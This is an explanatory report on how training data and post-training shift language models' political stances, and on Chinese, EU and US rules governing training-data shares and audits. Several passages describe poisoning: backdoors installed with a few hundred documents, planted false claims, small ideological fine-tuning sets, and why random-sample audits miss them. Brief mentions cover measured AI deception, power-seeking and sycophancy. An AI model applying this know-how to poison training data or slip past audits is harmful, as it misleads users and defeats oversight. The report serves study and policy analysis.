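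Several things could explain why this effect survived better than the preferences between companies. Tice and colleagues added about a hundred times as many tokens as Graf and colleagues did in their largest run, and used millions of different documents instead of 40 repeated texts. They also included multiple-choice questions late in pretraining and again in post-training, so the models had already been trained on the test format. Their post-training data also had little to do with the situations in the test. Its safety examples mostly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI.

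### The lean of post-training data

Post-training data can also have its own political lean. Olmo 3's instruction data is 3 gigabytes, less than a thousandth the size of its main pretraining corpus, Dolma 3. Ceron and colleagues found that about 2.5% of the documents in its post-training data take a political side, compared with 5.4% in pretraining corpora. But the post-training documents that do take a side are more one-sided.

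| Olmo 3 training data | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Left-leaning part of documents that take a side |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | 1.77 | 64% |
| Instruction data | 6.28 | 86% |
| Preference data | 4.46 | 82% |

Olmo's base model already leans the same way as the post-trained versions on all eight policies, though two of its stances are too weak to distinguish from neutral. Post-training therefore didn't create the direction of these stances, but it may have strengthened them. Stances in the instruction data are significantly stronger than those in the pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies. Some of the apparent strengthening may be a measurement artifact, because base models often fail to give a usable answer.

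Both stages lean the same way in Olmo, so we can't tell from it which one matters more. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) changed the instruction data while keeping the base model the same. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca supported the position in question. The models moved toward the stance most common in their fine-tuning data. After training on WildChat, the probability that the smaller Llama model would give a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca left that probability almost unchanged but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

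*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) seems to find the opposite. It swapped instruction datasets between base models and found that cognitive biases, such as errors in judgement that people also make, mostly followed the base model. The two results can both be right, because conversations directly demonstrate whether to take a side on immigration, while few instruction examples demonstrate a particular error of reasoning.

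### What preference training can change

Preference training with standard data changed stances less than instruction tuning in most of Bhatia and colleagues' tests. In that data, people or models had usually chosen between two answers that took similar positions, preferring one for its style or length. However, one preference-training method raised support on climate change by 27 points.

Bhatia and colleagues trained models on pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it, and found that the result depended on the training method. Direct preference optimization raised support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers supported it, but moved the model only part of the way toward opposition when they opposed it. Proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method, hardly moved the model in either direction, probably because it penalizes departures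 from the starting model.

This penalty has a simple consequence. In the ideal case that Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe, training multiplies the starting probability of an answer *y* by a factor that grows with its reward *r*:

*P*(after) ∝ *P*(before) · exp(β*r*),

where β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty. For two opposed answers A and B, this gives

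log odds after = log odds before + β(*r*_A − *r*_B).

Suppose pretraining leaves one model with a 50% probability for side A and another with 70%, and preference training then lowers the log odds of A by 2.5 in both. The probabilities become 8% and 16%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 8, but the difference in log odds is still 0.85. In this idealized case, preference training masks the effect of the corpus without removing any of it, and researchers who compare only percentages could wrongly conclude that the effect had been erased.

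That doesn't explain the drop in Graf and colleagues' larger models. Their scores ended close to 50%, where the percentage scale isn't compressed, and their fine-tuning had no such penalty.

Pretraining can also affect the reward used in post-training. Developers often use a reward model, a language model retrained to score answers by how much people would like them. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data and used them to rank words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. The pretrained models already differed in the same way.

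With one set of 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs from another source, and a comparison with Qwen, a third model family, still showed a gap at that point. A base model's preferences can therefore influence the scores meant to correct them. However, these models differ in much more than their corpora, so the experiment can't show which text produced the gap.

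### A hundred examples on one topic

Much smaller datasets can shift a finished model's stances if all the examples lean the same way. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on left- or right-leaning answers about a single topic in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* Training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race made it lean strongly right on science. As few as 100 examples shifted answers across topics, and the effect persisted when ideological examples made up only 2% of the fine-tuning data.

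*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports similar results with material that looks harmless. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, factually defensible answers about economics that favoured free markets also moved its answers on criminal justice and the environment to the right. Left-leaning answers to the same economics questions moved the model left. After training on 100 answers that preferred country music to pop and hip-hop, the model scored 0.65 on a 0-to-1 scale of extreme right-wing content, up from 0.09 before training.

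The model trained on free-market economics also became more extreme on leading questions that invited hard-left views, rising from 0.11 to 0.31, so a shift along a left–right line doesn't explain all of the change. Fine-tuning may have made the model more willing to go along with any leading question.

In the most informative comparison, Graham and colleagues put five of the examples in the original model's prompt instead of training on them. The model's answers on other topics moved in the same direction as after fine-tuning, but less far. The link between economics and other opinions must therefore have been in the model before fine-tuning. This resembles the "personas" that Joshi and colleagues proposed.

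*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a possible mechanism for stance shifts that spread across topics. It identifies some neurons (single units in the network) that affect political stance on every topic and others that affect it mainly on one. Copying the general neurons from a right-leaning fine-tuned model into the original model shifted its stances to the right across topics, while copying the topic-specific ones changed its stance mostly on the topic concerned.

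### Training for even-handedness

Developers use post-training to reduce political leanings. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT should have no political bias. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), OpenAI measured 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had trained Claude not to sway users on high-stakes political questions and had rewritten its system prompt to discourage unsolicited opinions. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and Anthropic was still publishing an evaluation of political even-handedness in mid-2026.

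These scores depend on what the grader counts as even-handed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a second round of grading by GPT-5, whose scores differed most from the first round's on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

A high score is also weak evidence about the corpus. A model can treat requests from both sides alike and still give one side's answer a higher probability when it has to choose. Part of the improvement may come from the system prompt, which changes no parameters and so can't erase what the model learned. Readers could isolate the effect of post-training only if the developer published the stances of both the base model and the finished model without its system prompt.

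### Erased, masked or selected

Post-training plausibly erased the preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models. Their test compares probabilities, so it should detect a preference too weak to appear in written answers, but it could miss one that appears only with other kinds of prompt. Erasure can't be the general rule, because most of the difference between Tice and colleagues' models survived the same post-training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also cites earlier safety research in which post-training had trouble removing behaviours learned in pretraining.

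If post-training only masks a model's lean, later training on unrelated text might uncover it. Tice and colleagues tested this by training their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment rates stayed close to their levels after post-training and didn't return to those of the base models. This is evidence that post-training did more than mask the lean, at least for these models and this choice of text.

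The idea that post-training selects among tendencies already learned in pretraining fits a wider range of results. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer already exist in the base version of Llama 3.1. Instruction tuning more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest of these heads, but hardly changed the heads that retrieve the answer itself.

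Finished models can also still express more than one political position. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models personas with explicit political views, and all those with at least 70 billion parameters moved toward the intended position. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that a short biography of the user was enough to move models left when it described the user as liberal and right when it described the user as conservative.

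The trouble with selection is that it can explain almost any outcome after the fact. A fair test would need base models that differ only in whether they read a set of documents supporting side B of a real dispute. Researchers would train each version several times to measure chance differences. They would then give copies of every base model three kinds of post-training: one that never mentions the dispute, one that favours side A and one that favours side B. The three readings predict different gaps between the models that read the documents and those that didn't:

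| Test after post-training | If erased | If masked | If selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions | No gap | Small gap | Gap depends on the post-training data |
| Questions in the style of side B's documents | No gap | Small gap | Large gap |
| Neutral questions after unrelated further training | No gap | Gap returns | Gap stays as post-training left it |
| Response to a few dozen examples favouring B | Same in both | Stronger in models that read B | Stronger in models that read B |

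The researchers should report log odds as well as percentages, because percentages can hide a gap when answers are near 0% or 100%. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their models at about $35,000, so six base models of that size would cost around $210,000. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining would be much cheaper, because all six models could share the earlier training. But text seen late in pretraining seems to have a stronger effect, so the cheaper version could overstate how much of an ordinary corpus's influence reaches users.

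## What existing rules say about shares of training data

A government that wants to influence what models say about contested claims can regulate the training text, the answers, or both. Rules about training text can set a maximum or minimum share for some kind of content, or require developers to disclose what they used. China's national standard for generative AI specifies a percentage. Rules in the European Union and the United States mostly require disclosure or regulate the finished system.

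### China's 5% limit

The standard is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025). China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued it jointly with the country's standards agency in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025.

Before collecting data from a source, a developer must check a random sample of it, and may not collect from that source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, the developer must sample the data again and may not train on it if the share is above 5%. A source can be a website's domain name, a company that supplies data, or an open-source dataset.

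The 5% is a share of one source, not a corpus share or an on-topic share. The limit is the same whether a forum has a thousand posts or a hundred million. The definition doesn't specify whether a ready-made dataset such as CulturaX counts as one source or whether each website in it counts as a separate source.

Developers must also filter all their training data to remove illegal and unhealthy content, including data from sources that fall within the 5% limit. They can use keyword lists, classification models (programs that sort text into categories) and manual checks.

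An appendix describes how to audit the result. For each type of data, such as text or images, the auditor picks at least 4,000 items at random and checks them by hand. At least 96% must be acceptable, which allows up to 160 failures in a sample of 4,000. The auditor also runs keyword searches or classification models on at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

If every source is exactly at the 5% limit, and the hand and technical checks judge items the same way, the developer's filter would have to remove about a fifth of the unacceptable items to raise the share of acceptable items to 96%, and about three fifths to raise it to 98%.

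The standard is stricter about examples that people or programs have labelled to teach a model particular tasks. The developer must check a sample of every batch by hand and discard the whole batch if the sample contains any illegal and unhealthy content.

### What counts toward the limit

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups.

| Group | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism or pornography, spreading false and harmful information |
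| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful content in medical or financial services |

The 5% limit applies mainly to the combined total of the 29 types in the first four groups, so one website could exceed it because of pirated novels and another because of political articles.

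Several of the political types depend on the position a text takes. An article arguing for Taiwan's independence would presumably count as undermining national unity, while one arguing for unification would not, so the ceiling restricts only one side of a dispute like this. SAMR's draft *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024) has the same four groups. Similarly, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated these documents, says the draft's idea of safety includes censoring text that criticizes Communist Party rule or shows China in a bad light.

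### Where the figure came from

The 5% limit goes back at least to October 2023, when it appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The draft required developers to blacklist any source above the limit and not train on it.

The final version of that document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), replaced the blacklist with checks before and after collection. The May 2024 draft of the national standard kept both checks. The 2025 standard then specified random sampling and defined "source". Neither of TC260's documents explains why the limit is 5%.

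The definition of "illegal and unhealthy" has changed more than the numerical limit. The 2023 draft took the term from older rules on online content, which list 11 illegal and nine unhealthy types. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, these include both opposition to the basic principles of China's constitution and exaggerated headlines, so clickbait could have counted toward the limit. The 2025 standard refers instead to its own list of 29 types.

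The audit thresholds of 96% and 98% also date from the 2023 draft. They were requirements in the main text of both TC260 documents, but the 2025 standard moves them to an appendix of reference methods. The 5% limit and the duty to filter all data remain in the main text.

### Legal force and the filing of services

The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which companies don't have to follow unless another rule or a contract requires it. The binding rules are the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, or Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They prohibit services from generating much of the same political content. They also require companies to take effective measures against discrimination when selecting training data, but set no percentage. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a company that develops a model without offering it to the public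 there is exempt.

The recommended standard matters mainly because of its role in filing. Under the Interim Measures, a company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilize people has to complete a safety assessment and file with the authorities. SAMR wrote the 2025 standard to support filing, primarily for such services. Similar duties already applied to recommendation algorithms from 2022, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI law by 解, 任 and 周 (2026).

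Under TC260's 2024 document, the company or an outside assessor checks the service against each provision and records whether it conforms. If it doesn't, the company has to explain why, and it can argue that a different measure makes the service equally safe. Senior managers sign the assessment report, and the company submits it when filing. A source above 5% could therefore lead to questions or delay instead of an automatic penalty, although the authorities may be stricter in practice than the document suggests.

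China may adopt more binding rules. In July 2026 it began work on a mandatory national standard for AI agents, and its economic planning agency promised to speed up work on a general AI law, according to the Chinese industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026) from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. The bulletin's accounts of these announcements do not mention shares of training data.

### Tests of the model's answers

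The Chinese standard also covers what the finished model writes. At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of all 31 types of risk. The reference method draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, which includes at least 50 for each type of political content or discrimination. The test applies to the model's original output, so a company shouldn't be able to pass by adding a filter that blocks unacceptable answers.

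A further test requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, such as attempts to obtain prohibited content, and to refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample comes from a question bank that covers China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that declined every question about Chinese politics would fail.

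Developers must also take technical measures to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This requirement directly concerns the positions a model takes, but it sets no numerical target. The stricter 2023 draft required answers to match mainstream perception and contain no errors.

The standard covers planted text separately: developers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example through further training. It doesn't set an acceptable amount of poisoned data.

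### Evidence of enforcement

Chinese regulators ran a campaign against non-compliant AI products in 2025, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began another four-month campaign in April 2026. It included checks on model registration, safety reviews and the security of training datasets, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The first phase targeted unsafe training-data practices and data poisoning, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026).

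MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reports that regulators had removed more than 14,000 illegal AI products and nine open-source datasets by early July. The dataset removals show that regulators act against training data, but not that anyone measured those datasets against the 5% limit. Better evidence would be a published case in which regulators rejected a source or a filing for exceeding that limit.

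Other actions had different grounds or an unclear outcome. In April 2026, regulators punished three platforms for failing to label AI-generated content, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application over data security* (2026) names Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu and DeepSeek in connection with the results of the larger campaign, but the companies named there were not necessarily penalized.

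CSET also considers it unclear how far China can enforce the standard's more demanding provisions, because its AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

### Rules in the European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act regulates the composition of training data only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Their data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. A hiring system trained almost entirely on men's applications might fail this test. The Act sets no percentage, and representing groups of people is different from representing each side of a political dispute. The requirement won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, because the EU has postponed the duties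 for high-risk systems.

A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models, including those behind most chatbots. Their developers have to publish a summary of the content used for training, a duty that has applied to new models since August 2025. Under the European Commission's template, they list the main datasets and the website domains that supplied the most text. For large companies, this means the top 10% of domains by amount of content. The 10% threshold applies only to disclosure and doesn't limit how much of any content the corpus may contain. A reader can learn from the list that a state news agency was a major source, but developers don't have to disclose what share of the text on a subject takes each side.

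California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic text. The law doesn't limit any kind of content or require a breakdown by political position.

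US federal rules deal with models' answers. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy: they should be truthful, and they should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour ideological positions. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on putting these principles into contracts. A developer can show compliance through documents such as the system prompt and the results of evaluations. The rules don't require a particular balance of training text or set a pass mark like China's 90%.

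The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has also addressed outputs. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所, lists a July 2026 draft policy statement from the Commission on the manipulation of AI outputs.

These rules differ both in what they regulate and in whether they use numbers:

| Rule | Kind of rule | What it covers | Numerical limit |
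|---|---|---|---|
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Ceiling | Illegal and unhealthy content in each source | At most 5% |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Output test | Answers free of the 31 listed risks | At least 90% |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Data quality | Representative data for the intended use | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Disclosure | Public summary of training content | None |
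| California's AB 2013 | Disclosure | Public summary of datasets | None |
| US executive order on federal purchases | Output requirement | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality | None |

### How close any rule comes to a floor

A second Chinese standard, GB/T 45652-2025, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), deals only with training data. It took effect on the same day as the main standard, repeats the 5% limit, and puts the 96% and 98% thresholds in its main text. Two of its clauses come closest, among existing rules, to setting minimum shares.

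The first clause requires several sources for each type of data, with each source supplying at least 1% of that type. Text in one language is a type, as are code and images. If every website were a separate source, all the Chinese text in a corpus could come from no more than 100 websites, which would rule out ordinary web data. The section on audits refers to each *kind* of source, so the 1% may apply to broad classes such as websites, outside organizations and users. On either reading, the clause sets no minimum for any language or point of view, so a developer could satisfy it with several sources that all take the same side.

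The second clause requires developers who use foreign data to include a "reasonable proportion" of domestic data in the same batch of training. "Foreign" here means from outside mainland China, so it includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Neither this standard nor GB/T 45654-2025, which has a similar clause, defines a reasonable proportion. A corpus with no foreign data passes the audit in GB/T 45654-2025, so the rule can require developers to include domestic text but not foreign text.

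The 2023 draft was more balanced, telling developers to combine domestic and foreign sources reasonably whether or not they had planned to use both. CSET read this as a demand for more foreign-language text. The 2024 document made the clause conditional by adding "if it is necessary to use foreign corpora". The draft of GB/T 45652 from the same year had neither the domestic-data clause nor the 5% and 1% figures, so SAMR added all three for the final version.

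Another Chinese proposal, the December 2025 draft of rules for AI services that imitate human personalities, directed developers to use datasets that fit core socialist values and reflect traditional Chinese culture, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The draft set no share for such content. The final rules took effect in July 2026.

None of the Chinese, European or American rules described here sets a minimum percentage for text in a national language, for domestic text or for each side of a political dispute. A legislator who wanted such a minimum would have to specify what the percentage is measured against, since 10% for one side of a dispute could mean 10% of the whole corpus, of each source, or of the text on that subject.

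## Whether a percentage rule can control what a model asserts

A percentage rule can be a ceiling, which limits some kind of content, or a floor, which guarantees it a minimum share. None of the experiments described so far compared models trained with and without such a rule, so the evidence is indirect. China's 5% limit is the most useful test case for ceilings, because the standard that contains it also describes how to audit a corpus.

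### The size of the ceiling

Zhang and colleagues shifted models' answers with planted text that made up 0.1% of the corpus. China's limit is 5%, which is 50 times as high, and up to 2% of the data may fail the technical check after filtering, which is 20 times as high. A corpus could apparently pass the audit with far more one-sided text than the experiments needed.

A defender of the standard could fairly reply that the 5% limit applies to each source before filtering and isn't a permitted final level, which would make the 50-fold comparison irrelevant. But the standard still allows 2% to remain after filtering. In a corpus the size of CulturaX, that is 126 billion tokens, about 2,400 times as many as Graf and colleagues planted in any of their models.

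But the remaining text would cover 29 kinds of content and many subjects, while Graf and colleagues planted text about a single pair of companies in each model's training data. If that remaining text were spread evenly over 10,000 disputes, each would get 0.0002% of the corpus, a fifth of the lowest share they tested. That is still 12.6 million tokens per dispute, and in their small models the effect levelled off at far fewer tokens. Whether 12.6 million tokens would matter in a much larger corpus depends on how much other text contradicts them. The standard doesn't require an even spread, so most of the 2% could concern one dispute.

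A limit on each source works best against websites that publish little besides the restricted content. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. At 1,000 tokens each, these would make up about 0.06% of a corpus the size of CulturaX, far below a 5% limit for the whole corpus. But if a law limited pro-Russian propaganda to 5% of each source, nearly every site in the network would exceed the limit.

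Such a limit does much less to exclude copies on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese state-coordinated text. If another country set a 5% limit on this material, a blog that reprinted one official article in every 50 posts (2%) would pass, and only the filter could remove the article.

### The total behind the percentage

A single limit on a framing's share of the corpus is looser for small subjects than for large ones. Suppose lawmakers want to keep a framing below 10% of the text on its subject. If the subject takes up 1% of the corpus, the ceiling should be 0.1% of the corpus. For a minor border dispute that takes up 0.001%, it should be 0.0001%. A ceiling of 0.1% for both would allow the framing to fill every document about the border dispute.

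In real corpora, a source's share of the text on a topic can be much larger than its share of the whole. State-coordinated text is 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX but almost 24% of those that mention certain leaders or institutions. The on-topic share also seems to affect a model's answers more. Churina and colleagues found that false answers became several times as common when false text rose from 10% to 50% of the new text about a fact.

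A ceiling can also remove too much and leave one side of a dispute unopposed. China presumably intends this for subjects such as Taiwan. Elsewhere it could happen by accident, because filters for offensive text also remove ordinary discussion.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters that developers use on pretraining data. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual words that the makers of C4 used flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A developer who relied on this list would lose a good deal of text about transgender people without having set any limit on how much to include. However, the audit didn't train any models, and a sentence can mention a group without supporting it.

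Lawmakers could avoid the problem by limiting on-topic share. They would then have to decide which documents belong to a topic, and text on one topic can change a model's answers on another. Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's answers on criminal justice by fine-tuning it on answers about economics, all of which passed moderation. An auditor counting documents about crime would have found none. This spillover may be weaker in pretraining, where text on one narrow subject is much less concentrated.

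### More documents as the corpus grows

A ceiling of 0.001% allows a million tokens of a framing into a corpus of 100 billion tokens, and 100 million into a corpus of 10 trillion. Souly and colleagues installed a backdoor with 250 documents that contained only 420,000 tokens. To keep those documents out of the larger corpus, the ceiling would have to be about 0.000004%.

This objection is strongest for backdoors. With a contested claim, the competing text grows along with the corpus, so a fixed percentage would have the same effect at every size if models simply matched frequencies. Graf and colleagues found that larger models trained on more text shifted further at the same low share. Their results suggest that, as models and corpora grow, a fixed percentage would probably allow somewhat more influence and a fixed number of documents somewhat less.

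A limit on the number of documents may have to be very low to have much effect. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, a 2026 paper, researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 false facts and varied the number of documents about each. The model's rate of belief was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500, so cutting 500 documents to 100 would have lowered the rate by only an eighth. These figures don't apply directly to pretraining, which dilutes documents much more than fine-tuning does, but additional documents might have a similarly diminishing effect there.

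### Whether removing text removes the stance

The best evidence for filtering comes from work on dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering text related to biological threats out of pretraining data produced models that lacked this knowledge and resisted later tampering. Filtering gave no such lasting protection against toxic language or attempts to comply with harmful requests. The paper suggests that this is because precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, which a developer can remove.

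Removing toxic text can even make later corrections harder. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models trained on mixtures of C4 and posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. More 4chan text made the base models more toxic. But when the researchers then steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on more 4chan text became less toxic than the others, up to a certain proportion of that text. Tice and colleagues found a similar result with documents about misaligned AI.

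A contested claim could resemble either case. The false story about arson arrests in Australia is specific, and a model could only have learned it from certain posts, so removing those posts should work. A general lean on immigration probably comes from many kinds of text, including text about other subjects. Ceilings therefore seem more promising against particular false stories than against political leanings, though nobody has compared the two directly.

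### What an audit by sampling can find

An auditor can enforce a ceiling only by finding the content it limits. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, and 250 of them carry a planted framing. The hand check in the Chinese standard requires a random sample of at least 4,000. The chance that a sample of this size contains even one planted document is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. For a 95% chance of drawing one, the auditor would have to read about 12 million documents.

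If planted documents make up 0.1% of the corpus, the sample has a 98% chance of containing at least one. The corpus still passes, because the auditor would expect to find about four and the standard allows 160. The figures in the table are for an auditor who recognizes every planted document and a corpus with no other unacceptable documents.

| Planted documents in a billion | Corpus share | Expected number in the sample | Chance of drawing at least one | Result of the hand check |
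|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.000025% | 0.001 | 0.1% | Pass |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.04 | 4% | Pass |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 4 | 98% | Pass |
| 40 million | 4% | 160 | Nearly 100% | Pass about half the time |
| 50 million | 5% | 200 | Nearly 100% | Almost always fail |

The technical check covers at least a tenth of the data, so it would include about 25 of the 250 planted documents and about 100 million others. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary document in a thousand would produce 100,000 false alarms, or 4,000 for every planted document. Even without false alarms, the 98% pass mark would allow 2 million documents to fail.

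Random sampling is better suited to the limit on each source if the samples are large, but the standard's clauses on sources don't set a sample size. If a developer checks 100 documents from a website where 6% of the content is unacceptable, the website will pass about 44% of the time. With 4,000 documents, it will pass less than 1% of the time.

An auditor who knows which dispute to look for can do much better by searching the corpus for documents about it and sampling 4,000 of them. That sample is large enough to estimate each side's share of the documents about that dispute to within about 1.5 percentage points. This method would still miss a planted claim about a subject nobody thought to check.

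### Errors and disagreements in the labels

These calculations assume that someone can tell which documents carry the framing. Keywords are little help, since a search for "arson" finds both the false story about the bushfires and the corrections to it. Classifiers also make mistakes, and may make more on one side than the other.

Ceron and colleagues' method identified 59% of left-leaning news articles and 75% of right-leaning ones. If we ignore false alarms, a corpus with equal numbers of each would appear to be 44% left-leaning. A developer who added left-leaning articles until the method labeled equal numbers of each would end up with a corpus that was 56% left-leaning. On a sample of documents from Dolma, the method identified 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones, so the distortion would be smaller there.

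People also disagree about which side a document takes. When two annotators labelled whether documents supported or opposed each policy, their agreement ranged from 0.89 on environmental protection to 0.48 on restrictive financial policy, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the uncertainty in any measured balance therefore comes from how the sides are defined, and a better classifier can't remove it.

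The annotators in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues had similar trouble deciding the broader question of whether to remove a text at all. Their agreement scored 0.46 on the same scale, although they gave the same answer 85% of the time. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. That figure comes from two students' judgments of 500 sentences, many of them chosen because automated systems disagreed about them, so it probably overstates the filters' error rate on ordinary text. Still, the audit suggests that the measured share of "unhealthy" content depends a good deal on who measures it.

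### Floors and equal shares

Instead of a ceiling, a legislator might require each side of a dispute to have a minimum or equal share of the pretraining data. Equal numbers of documents don't guarantee equal influence, because models also respond to style, as Li and colleagues found, and to consistency, repetition and timing. Post-training can then override the stance a model learned in pretraining.

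A rule could try to weight documents by their influence, but the research doesn't provide reliable weights. Slocum and colleagues had a language model rewrite their training documents so that the people and institutions in them seemed more or less credible. This had no strong effect on how firmly the trained model held the planted claim. It mattered more whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly. Li and colleagues did find an effect of style, so the influence of a "credible" document seems to depend on the experiment.

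Lawmakers would also have to choose the positions. In the dispute about the voting age, if each of the four positions (18, 17, 16 or a local trial) got an equal share of the text, supporters of change would get three quarters of it. They would get half, divided among three proposals, if each side got an equal share.

A rule that guarantees each side of a factual dispute a minimum share of the pretraining data might protect a falsehood. Most people would object to reserving a share for the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest, so someone has to decide which disputes are open enough to deserve a minimum.

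The case for floors is much stronger when a language or viewpoint is almost absent. Bergmanis and colleagues trained TildeOpen, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on 34 European languages. They had only 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian, about 0.5% of their unique text, and repeated it to raise its share of the training text to about 1.1%. They also gave all the languages roughly equal exposure during the first 7.5% and last 25% of training.

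Professional editors found fewer than one mistake per 100 words in TildeOpen's Latvian, compared with three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. The Estonian results were similar, but the differences were smaller. The test was small, with two editors per language and a few thousand words from each model. The researchers couldn't afford to train a version without the extra Latvian, so some of the improvement may come from other choices, such as a tokenizer designed for these languages. Gemma 2 did better on tests of knowledge. The results support giving small languages a larger share of the training data to improve grammar and vocabulary, but they aren't evidence about political stances.

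The argument for a floor on a neglected viewpoint is that a model with too few exposures to it may be unable to state it even when asked. The floor would then best be set as a number of varied documents, since a percentage would require more of them as the corpus grew. Developers without enough documents would have to repeat the ones they have, but *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeating a small part of the training data made models worse at predicting new text.

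### Filtering a topic out of one language

TildeOpen is also a rare documented example of a developer removing political text by topic. Bergmanis and colleagues first blocked websites on public and custom lists, in every language, including Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted, and the Pravda network. The remaining Russian data still contained a good deal of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so they used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

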